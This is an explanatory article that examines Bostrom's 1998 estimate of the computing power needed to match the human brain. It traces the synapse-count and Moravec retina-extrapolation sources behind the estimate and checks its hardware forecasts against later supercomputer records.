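# The human-brain computation estimate in Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and its sources

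## What Bostrom estimated and why

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain, then projected the growth of supercomputers to work out when such a machine could exist. He put the requirement between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. By "superintelligence" he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He set out the case for expecting one in the first third of the twenty-first century.

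Bostrom wrote the paper in 1997, while he was at the London School of Economics. Version 1.1, dated 10 December of that year (Bostrom, 1997), already has both figures and all four dates. The *International Journal of Futures Studies* published the paper in 1998. Bostrom revised it that October and began adding postscripts, but he never changed the two figures in the main text. The first two postscripts, from October 1998 and August 2000, report on new supercomputers. In the third, from October 2005, he announced that a machine had passed the lower figure. In the fourth, from March 2008, he explained how much confidence he had meant to express.

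### Why the paper needed a figure for the brain

Bostrom first argued that computers will at some point have as much raw power as a brain. He then expected neuroscientists to learn enough about the brain's learning rules and initial wiring for programmers to imitate them, and offered "a wild guess" of about fifteen years for this, which gives 2012. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be short. Even without better software, a machine that thinks like a human would think twice as fast on hardware that was twice as fast, and AIs would also help to build better AIs. He doubted that anyone would stop development before superintelligence, given the commercial and military rewards.

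Only the hardware stage is suited to numerical estimates. Supercomputer speeds were on record and had grown steadily enough to project, and the brain estimate provides the target speed that the projection needs.

Bostrom also used the estimate to answer sceptics who might reasonably expect AI research to keep disappointing, as it had in the 1970s and 1980s. He replied that AI researchers in those decades had worked on computers of about 10^6 operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. If a human brain performs at least 10^14 operations per second, those computers were too slow by a factor of at least a hundred million, and the researchers' failures are weak evidence about what better machines could do. Bostrom took this account from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who is also his source for the 10^14 figure.

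Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts. Joseph Carlsmith described these "classic" forecasts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He also gave the basic objection that hardware is useless without the right software, which may be very hard to create. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all knew this. Carlsmith added a sharper form of the objection from machine learning, where developers train a system instead of writing out its rules. Training can take vastly more computation than running the trained system. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

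Bostrom's figures cover only the computing power needed to run a machine equivalent to a human brain, not the computation needed to train it. He imagined a machine that learns as a child does, by interacting with the people and objects around it. A machine with exactly the computing power of a brain would presumably take as many years to learn this way as a child does.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

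Both of Bostrom's figures depend on facts about nerve cells, or neurons, which specialise in sending and receiving signals. The brain has around 100 billion of them. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The cell's outer membrane has a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps, which is called a spike.

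The spike travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending lies close to another neuron, and the junction between the two is a synapse. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the second neuron's voltage, which makes that neuron more or less likely to spike. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this change as the synapse's weight, which itself changes with the past activity of the two cells. A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Spikes through synapses are the basic way brain cells affect one another, but Carlsmith listed several others, including chemicals that spread through wider regions and direct electrical links.

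### Three units of computing speed

Bostrom measured computation in "ops", or operations per second, but never defined an operation. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a computer program, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers or adding them. Carlsmith used FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.

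In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec rated the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, which Bostrom recorded as 10^14 ops. The two units are only roughly equal. A program that adds two floating-point numbers may also need instructions to fetch them and store the answer, so one FLOP can take several instructions, while some processors carry out several additions with a single instruction. Bostrom's upper figure uses "operation" even more loosely, because it starts as a count of bits passing through synapses. Carlsmith defines an operation as whatever step an analyst chooses to treat as basic, which allows all of these uses.

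For the most powerful supercomputers of 1998, ratings in MIPS and FLOP/s differed by a factor of perhaps two or three. Moravec credited these machines with "a few million MIPS", or a few times 10^12 instructions per second. The fastest was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and TOP500's *ASCI Red* entry gives its measured speed as 1.338 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The difference is small beside the thousandfold range between Bostrom's figures, but it is enough to move a predicted date by a year or two.

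Bostrom also considered memory but decided he could ignore it. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse that passes 100 signals a second takes something like 100 operations per second to imitate, so a fast enough computer would have about 100 bytes for each synapse. Bostrom thought a synapse stores closer to one byte. Later experience casts doubt on this argument. Carlsmith reported that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's understanding was that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling.

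### From operations to dates

Bostrom used Moore's law to convert the two figures into years, stating it as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. He acknowledged that the law's definition is unclear, since Gordon Moore had written about the density of circuits on a chip, and the doubling time had changed from one year to two and back towards one. He therefore did each calculation twice, with doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

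Bostrom started from 1.5 × 10^12 ops for the fastest supercomputer of December 1997. This is a reasonable round figure for ASCI Red, which, according to TOP500, had a theoretical peak of 1.453 × 10^12 FLOP/s in June 1997 and, after an expansion, 1.830 × 10^12 by November. Using the machine's measured speed or its November peak instead would shift Bostrom's dates by less than six months.

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target speed to the starting speed. That ratio is about 67 for the lower figure, which takes 6.1 doublings, and about 67,000 for the upper figure, which takes 16.0.

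| Target | Doubling time | Date by this arithmetic | Bostrom's printed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 12 months | start of 2004 | 2004 |
| 10^14 ops | 18 months | start of 2007 | 2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 12 months | start of 2014 | 2015 |
| 10^17 ops | 18 months | start of 2022 | 2024 |

Three of the four printed dates are a year or two late. Bostrom did not show his working, but two small assumptions reproduce all four. The first is that he rounded up to whole doublings. Six doublings bring 1.5 × 10^12 to 0.96 × 10^14, just short of the target, so he would have needed a seventh, which ends in December 2004 or June 2008. The second is that he used the upper figure before rounding it. The inputs he multiplied to get 10^17 come to 2.5 × 10^17, which takes eighteen whole doublings and leads to December 2015 or December 2024.

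Bostrom himself pointed out a larger weakness. He did not think Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. After that, he wrote, forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically feasible. Both dates for the upper figure fall after 2012. He saw no particular reason for the trend to stop then, but by his own standard these dates deserve much less trust than those for the lower figure.

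### When the machines arrived

The hardware forecast still did well. Since 1993, TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large system of linear equations. The leader in TOP500's *June 2005* list (2005) was IBM's BlueGene/L, at 1.368 × 10^14 FLOP/s. By that November it had doubled in size and reached 2.806 × 10^14, and it was still the only system ever to have exceeded 10^14, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005). In his postscript of 30 October 2005, Bostrom gave the machine's speed as 2.6 × 10^14 ops and noted that it had exceeded Moravec's estimate. He had been too optimistic about the same family of machines in his postscript of August 2000, which had IBM's Blue Gene performing over 10^15 ops by around 2005.

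A supercomputer first passed the upper figure, 10^17 FLOP/s, in June 2018. TOP500's *June 2018* list (2018) gives 1.223 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Summit, an IBM machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018) confirms that it was the first system past 10^17. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which came online in June 2016, had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10^17 but a measured speed of 0.93 × 10^17. Supercomputers had passed the unrounded figure, 2.5 × 10^17, by 2020, when Carlsmith put Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17.

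Both crossings fall inside Bostrom's printed ranges. From ASCI Red in November 1997 to Summit in June 2018, the record doubled about every 15 months, halfway between his two assumed doubling times. Growth has since slowed to one doubling every two years. The fastest machine on the November 2026 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, runs at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). That is 22 times Bostrom's upper figure and 18 times the speed Summit reached more than eight years earlier.

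How far these machines exceed the brain estimates depends on the task, and Linpack suits supercomputers. LineShine also leads the ranking for the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, which depends much more on moving data in and out of memory. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports its score there as 2.2 × 10^16, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. That is well under Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17, which no listed machine has yet reached on that test. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that LineShine came only fourth in June 2026 on another benchmark, which is closer to AI work. If brain-like computation relies on memory as heavily as Izhikevich's simulation did, Linpack scores overstate how well these machines would perform it.

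The comparison also depends on cost. In his postscript of 2000, Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure is how much computing power a fixed sum will buy, and suggested 100 million dollars. Fugaku cost about a billion dollars, including development, so at the same rate 100 million would have bought roughly 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020, less than the upper figure. The same sum would have bought more computing power in graphics chips of the kind AI developers use. Carlsmith listed one, the V100, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for some 10,000 dollars. Ten thousand of them would have cost 100 million dollars, excluding the cost of housing and connecting them, and had a combined nominal 10^18 FLOP/s.

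Bostrom also warned that AI researchers might have to wait up to a decade longer than the owners of the best supercomputers for the same computing power. By 2020, researchers could buy a single chip, the V100, that matched his lower figure.

Bostrom was more cautious about superintelligence itself than the paper's abstract might suggest. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the abstract's word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

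## The synapse count behind 10^17

Bostrom's upper figure is the product of four assumed numbers: 10^11 neurons, 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron, 10^2 signals per second along each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The first two give 5 × 10^14 synapses in the whole brain. Together, these synapses pass 5 × 10^16 signals per second, or 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second. Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 and called it ops.

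Bostrom cited no source for any of the four inputs, and he introduced the last one with the word "say". He also didn't explain why bits should count as operations. He treated the result as an upper bound and thought the true value might be much lower.

### Bits and operations

A spike either arrives or does not, so it conveys at most one bit in any one time step. Bostrom did not say where the other four of his five bits come from. He may have meant the synapse's weight, which could take 32 different values with 5 bits.

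Even so, the 5 does not belong in a count of operations. In the simplest model of a synapse, a program responds to a spike by adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition whether the weight has 5 bits or 50. Carlsmith treated precision separately from the number of operations. His simplest model has one floating-point operation per spike, and he guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Bostrom compared his figure with supercomputer ratings, which count each addition of two complete numbers as one operation. Multiplying by 5 would make more sense if the ratings counted one-bit steps inside a processor. Without the 5, his product is 5 × 10^16.

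Researchers have since measured close to 5 bits at synapses, but that figure describes stored strength. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have the same history of signals, so a difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength, which closely tracks its size. In 17 pairs, from this block and two other animals, the sizes typically varied by only about 8%. Sizes across the whole block ranged over a factor of 60, which leaves room for at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits.

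One spike cannot convey a strength that precisely, because a spike often releases no chemical at the synapse. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they observed. At one spike per second, this takes about 22 minutes.

### Neurons and synapses

The neuron count is the most reliable of the four inputs. Goriely (2024) reports in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the figure of 100 billion became established in the literature around 1991 with no clear study behind it. The usual modern figure, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues. They dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension, stained the neurons' nuclei, and counted them in a sample.

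Azevedo's team had only four brains, all from men. Goriely calculated that so small a sample can only place the average number of neurons between 73 and 99 billion, with 95% confidence. A later study of five elderly women, by Roberto Lent's group, used the same technique and gave an average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges meet only at 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. Lent replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), defending the figure but recommending that scientists use it with caution. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* offers some support from a different technique, which samples intact tissue. Azevedo's results, excluding the cerebellum, fall within the paper's normal range. The dispute hardly matters for Bostrom's estimate, because even 61 billion neurons would lower his product by less than half.

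Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. A standard neuroscience textbook that Carlsmith quotes gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in total. Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 is within that range but may be a little high. Two of the studies Carlsmith lists put the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. The research group AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many as the cortex, which would make the total 2 × 10^14 to 3.5 × 10^14.

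Bostrom uses an average of 5,000 synapses per neuron, but the number also varies widely between cells. About 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which seem to have comparatively few synapses each. Neurons in the neocortex have about 7,000 on average by one count, and some large cells in the cerebellum have more than 100,000. Bostrom's computation estimate depends only on the total number of synapses, and his total is probably within a factor of two or three of the true number.

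### How often neurons fire

The firing rate is much further off. A neuron can fire 100 times a second, but the average is far lower. Carlsmith found that recordings in living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that at least 90% of neurons in the cat visual cortex almost never fire.

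Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, avoided this bias by asking how many spikes the human cortex's energy supply can support. After a spike, the firing neuron and the neurons that receive its signal must pump charged particles back across their membranes, using a molecule called ATP as fuel. Lennie scaled an existing energy budget for rat neurons up to the larger neurons of the human cortex and found that the pumps use about 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike.

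He then estimated the supply from measurements of glucose consumption in living people, which imply that the cortex produces about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Half of this goes to the pumps, which use most of it to keep cells at their resting voltage. About 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute are left for spikes. Shared among 19 billion cortical neurons, that is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second each, or one spike every six seconds.

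Lennie also tried a set of fairly extreme assumptions that all reduce the energy each spike uses or increase the energy available. These raised the average firing rate only to 0.94 Hz. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 Hz would use more than the whole body. At 100 Hz the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy, about seven times what the whole body uses.

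This argument applies to the average firing rate over the whole cortex. Single neurons in monkeys can briefly reach 100 Hz during a task, and Lennie allowed that a strongly stimulated visual cortex might average as much as 5 Hz. His argument also leaves out the cerebellum, where some cells fire almost constantly, but most of the brain's synapses are probably in the cortex. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) concludes from Lennie's analysis that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

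Merkle had published a rougher energy argument before Bostrom wrote. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) calculated that sending a spike one millimetre along an insulated axon takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Merkle assumed the brain could spend 10 watts on this and guessed that a signal passes one synapse per millimetre, which limits the brain to 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. On the same assumptions, Bostrom's 5 × 10^16 signals per second would take 250 watts, but Merkle put the brain's total consumption at 25 watts.

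Merkle's guess about the spacing of synapses was poor. Lennie's figures imply about 175 synapses per millimetre of axon inside the cortex. But Lennie treated those axons as uninsulated, and at roughly 10^-19 joules per ATP molecule, his figures also imply that each millimetre uses about 160 times as much energy as Merkle thought, so Merkle's two errors nearly cancel.

At 1 Hz and one operation per spike, Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses would perform 5 × 10^14 operations per second. This is 500 times less than his unrounded product, because the firing rate is 100 times lower and each spike counts as one operation instead of 5 bits. The result would be 8 × 10^13 at Lennie's 0.16 Hz, and 5 × 10^15 at 10 Hz, the top of the range that Carlsmith's experts tended to use. All three results assume that one addition is enough to imitate a synapse's response to a spike, which some neuroscientists dispute.

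### The 100 Hz as a time step

The 100 is easier to defend as the update rate of a simulation than as a firing rate. In a note to the calculation, Bostrom wrote that he had assumed a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, "corresponding to an average firing rate of 100 Hz". A simulation that advances in 10-millisecond steps takes 100 steps per second. If it updates every synapse at every step, it performs 5 × 10^16 updates per second however rarely the neurons fire, so Lennie's argument would not apply. The 5 could stand for five operations per update, which is not unreasonable.

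Some brain simulations work this way, and Carlsmith noted that several experts use it as their default method of estimating. Software for artificial neural networks is similarly inefficient, since it often multiplies by zero. But a programmer can avoid most of this work. In a large 2009 simulation of the cortex, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike reached it. With 10-millisecond steps, a whole brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^13 neuron updates per second, and the number of synapse updates would again depend on the firing rate.

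The time-step reading also conflicts with Bostrom's main text, which gives 100 Hz as the average frequency of signals along a synapse, both in the calculation and in his later argument about memory. The reading would make 10^17 a reasonable estimate for a simple, wasteful simulation, but it would not show that signals in the brain average 100 Hz.

Bostrom discussed the time step in response to the objection that 10 milliseconds may be too coarse to capture the exact timing of a neuron's inputs, which can affect whether it fires. He thought steps of about 1 millisecond would be fine enough, except perhaps for a few special tasks such as locating sounds with two ears. A simulation with 1-millisecond steps takes 1,000 steps per second instead of 100, so without optimisation it needs ten times as many operations. If the program computes only when spikes arrive, finer steps don't add work at the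 synapses, because the number of spikes stays the same.

Bostrom declined to add the factor of ten because he thought his other inputs were too high, and he noted that adding it would delay the later of his predicted dates by only three to five years. His judgement was good on the time-step reading. AI Impacts' estimate of the total number of synapses, which Carlsmith cites, is 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Multiplying 2.5 × 10^14, from the middle of that range, by 1,000 steps per second and one operation per update gives 2.5 × 10^17, which is Bostrom's unrounded figure.

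His upper bound depends on the assumption that a simple model of a neuron is good enough. In his 2005 postscript he described the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, a hundred times his original estimate, but his own figure of 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^20. He expected a successful simulation to provide hard evidence for an upper bound, but such a bound could be far above the computing power that intelligence requires.

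### Other synapse counts

Bostrom's method was common. Besides Merkle, Carlsmith quotes similar counts by the engineers Carver Mead (1990) and Rahul Sarpeshkar (1997), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), and Kurzweil (1999). The results differ mainly because the authors chose different synapse numbers and firing rates. Since the estimates share a method, they do little to confirm one another.

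| Count | Synapses | Average rate | Signals per second | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 Hz | 10^16 | 10^16 synapse operations per second |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 Hz | 10^17 | 10^16 complex operations per second |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 Hz | 10^14 | about 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 4.8 × 10^14 | 7.5 Hz | 3.6 × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second |
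| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 Hz | 5 × 10^16 | 10^17 ops |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 Hz | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second |

Four of the six estimates used rates of about 10 Hz, so Bostrom's 100 Hz was high even for the time. Sarpeshkar started from almost the same number of synapses as Bostrom but reached a total nearly 70 times lower than Bostrom's unrounded one. Kurzweil used an even higher rate than Bostrom, but described his result as conservatively high and acknowledged that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower. Mead's inputs multiply to 10^17, but he printed a different result, which would be correct for 10^15 synapses, the number Merkle used.

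Freitas counted each signal as one bit, then divided the total by 64 because the largest supercomputers worked on 64-bit numbers. Each signal therefore counts as 1/64 of an operation in his estimate and five operations in Bostrom's, a 320-fold difference even at the same firing rate. Neither conversion suits a program that performs one addition for each spike.

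## Moravec's retina extrapolation behind 10^14

Bostrom's lower figure comes from Moravec's extrapolation from the retina, not from synapses or firing rates. Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10^9 instructions per second to do the work of one retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), part of the web chapter that Bostrom cites, Moravec called the retina one of the best understood structures in the nervous system. It lies at the edge of the brain, so researchers can study it even in living animals, and its task is simple compared with the rest of the brain's. Robot vision programs perform similar tasks, and Moravec, who had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s, knew how many instructions they use.

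### From light to the optic nerve

A human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds, most of them light-sensitive cells. Horizontal cells average the signals from these cells over large patches of the image, and bipolar cells average them over smaller ones. Amacrine cells combine the averages, and about a million ganglion cells send the results to the brain through their axons, which form the optic nerve.

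A typical ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the image, where the centre and the surrounding ring have opposite effects. In one type, light on the centre makes the cell fire faster, and light on the ring makes it fire more slowly. Light on both produces a much weaker response than light on the centre alone. The cells therefore emphasise places where brightness changes, such as the edge of an object. A change in light also makes their firing jump and then settle, so a moving object strongly excites the cells near its edges. Moravec treated each optic-nerve fibre as the output of one edge or motion detector.

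### The calculation

Moravec's arithmetic has two steps:

10^6 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions per detection = 10^9 instructions per second

10^9 instructions per second × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

In his units, the retina is worth 1,000 MIPS.

The rate of ten detections per second is based on human perception, since people stop seeing images as separate at about ten per second. Carlsmith notes that Moravec knew people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using a rate of 50 would make the result five times as high.

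The figure of 100 instructions comes from robot vision and can be checked against an early essay by Moravec. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he reported that a PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds to subtract a local average from every point of a million-point picture using a tightly hand-coded program. He credited the machine with roughly one instruction per microsecond, so the program used about 160 instructions per point. Moravec later wrote of "at least 100" instructions per detection and, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), of "a few hundred". His figure of 100 is therefore at the low end of his own range, but it is probably low by no more than a factor of a few.

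These programs produce the same kind of result as the retina in whatever way takes the least computation, without simulating its cells. This gives an estimate based on them an advantage over a synapse count, as Moravec pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Paul Hughes and others. When Hughes objected that tiny tubes inside each neuron might do extra computing, Moravec replied that he had started from the whole retina, so his figure already covered every mechanism that contributes to its output. His reply holds as long as he had a full account of that output.

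### How 10^13 became 10^14

Moravec changed the second step of the calculation several times. In 1976 he extrapolated only to the visual system. He assumed that the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, and concluded that human vision was equivalent to 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then reduced this to 100,000 because a computer doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

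Moravec extended the method to the whole brain in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he explained that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. He chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", the geometric mean of the two ratios, and got 10^13. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled reaching 10^13 "by neuron count", but neuron count alone would have given 10^12.

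Moravec kept the compromise for years, including in *The Senses Have No Future*, where he compared the brain to a million robot computers of 1997. By December 1997, when the *Journal of Transhumanism* received *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he had switched to volume alone, and his estimate had risen to 10^14. The web chapter has the same calculation. Bostrom's dates for the lower bound would have been three to five years earlier with the older figure.

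In the 1998 article, Moravec supported the new figure with a comparison from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess ability was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if the brain performed 10^13 instructions per second, it would be about 1/3, which is hard to rule out.

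Moravec also used the computer industry's ratio of memory to speed, as did Bostrom. At one byte each, the brain's 10^14 synapses would store 10^14 bytes, which matches his estimate of the brain's speed. But he attributed the ratio in computers to what customers find convenient, which is a poor reason to expect the same ratio in a brain.

### Bostrom's version of the method

Bostrom described a different calculation, in which one takes "some part of the cortex" whose function computers can replicate, works out the computing power of an average neuron there, and multiplies by the number of neurons in the brain. He credited Moravec with doing this for the retina, but the retina is not part of the cortex, and Moravec multiplied by relative size, not the number of neurons.

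Moravec estimates that the retina performs 10^9 instructions per second with 10^8 neurons, or 10 per neuron. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons worked at that rate, the total would be 10^12 instructions per second, a factor of 100 below his estimate of 10^14. The computer Bostrom used as the starting point for his forecast already exceeded that total, at 1.5 × 10^12 ops.

Moravec reached 10^14 by assuming, in effect, that an average brain neuron does the work of 1,000 instructions per second, 100 times as much as a retinal neuron. Bostrom quoted the 1,000 correctly but did not mention that Moravec's figures imply only 10 instructions per second for a retinal neuron. Moravec doubted that even 1,000 instructions per second would be enough to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce the combined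 function of groups of about a thousand neurons.

### Neurons or volume

Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, argued in March 1998 that the brain's tissue differs too much from the retina's to compare them by volume, and that neuron count was the better basis. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratios give 10^12 to 10^13, which would make the estimate one or two orders of magnitude too large.

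Sandberg had separate reasons for a higher figure. The retina is flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more. He also made a rough count of the signals between columns, small groups of about 100 cortical neurons. He assumed 10^8 columns, each linked to 1% of the others, for a total of 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second per link and one instruction per spike, this gives 10^16 instructions per second. Like Bostrom's upper figure, this count assumes too high a firing rate. A more realistic 1 spike per second gives 10^14 instructions per second.

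Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy. He therefore expected brains to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of neurons. He suggested that a single neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

Moravec admitted that the retina was atypical and that he could not tell which way this biased the result. Vision is important and the retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue, which would make 10^14 too high. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, so evolution may have been free to find better designs there, in which case 10^14 would be too low.

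Moravec's argument for volume is reasonable, but his measurements of the retina were poor. He gave its area as less than a square centimetre and later put its weight at 0.02 grams. Carlsmith cites a 2010 estimate by Sarpeshkar of 25 square centimetres and 0.4 grams, twenty times as heavy. Sarpeshkar's area must be too large for one eye, because a human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, and a sphere of that size has a surface of only 18 square centimetres. A retina lining two-thirds of that sphere would cover about 12 square centimetres. At Sarpeshkar's thickness of 0.16 millimetres, the brain would have about 8,000 times the retina's volume. Moravec's method would then give 8 × 10^12, close to his figure in *Mind Children*.

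Carlsmith compared several ways of scaling up from the retina:

| Basis | Brain relative to retina | Result from Moravec's 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |

The results cover a thousandfold range, as wide as the gap between Bostrom's two figures. Moravec's 10^14 is at the top of the range for volume, the basis he chose. His argument about the resources neurons use would also support scaling by energy use, which gives a figure 25 times lower. Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use partly from its weight, so that figure is not fully independent.

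Scaling the retina estimate by synapse count gives the best support for 10^14. Moravec's own example of one large neuron doing the work of many small ones relies on the large one having more synapses. But the brain-to-retina synapse ratio depends on Sarpeshkar's figure of about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith did not know where that figure came from.

The scaling also assumes that brain tissue works much like retinal tissue. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex has a great deal of feedback. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist who models the retina, told Carlsmith that feedback might make the exact timing of spikes more important in the cortex. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), however, Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina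 to put an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He pointed out that the retina probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

### What else the retina computes

Moravec's 10^9 figure is incomplete because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. In experiments, the activity of ganglion cells keeps up with a moving object's true position or even its leading edge, although light-sensitive cells respond with a delay. If a regular series of flashes skips one, some neurons respond when the missing flash was due. Many ganglion cells also nearly stop firing while the eye jumps from one point to another and the image blurs.

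The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, although a spiking neuron's output varies by a factor of only about a hundred. Modeling this adjustment may not add much computation. Meister told Carlsmith that a three-variable model gets the chemistry about 80% right, and that the ordinary flow of signals through the retina would probably take most of the computation.

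Edge and motion programs cannot show how much computation all these functions need together. Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of real ganglion cells, and those spikes should reflect everything the retina does with the images shown to it. Carlsmith calculated how much computation two such networks need, and both need far more than Moravec estimated.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at above 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network takes in 40 successive images of 50 × 50 pixels and updates its prediction every 10 milliseconds. Each update takes about 2 × 10^8 floating-point operations, nearly all of them in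 the first layer, so the network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

The computation per cell falls as more cells share the network, because predicting another cell adds work only in the small final layer. A typical experiment has 5 to 15 cells, at about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s each. With 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of the input, each would take about 10^7 FLOP/s. Baccus, a co-author of the study, could easily imagine sharing on this scale, and Carlsmith used the lower figure. A million ganglion cells would then take 10^13 FLOP/s, compared with about 2 × 10^15 at the per-cell figure from the actual experiments.

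Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled the responses of primate retinal cells with a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier results back into each new step. The network captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the cells' responses. Carlsmith estimated that it needed about 10^5 operations every 0.83 milliseconds, or 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how many cells could share one network, so he allowed one per cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

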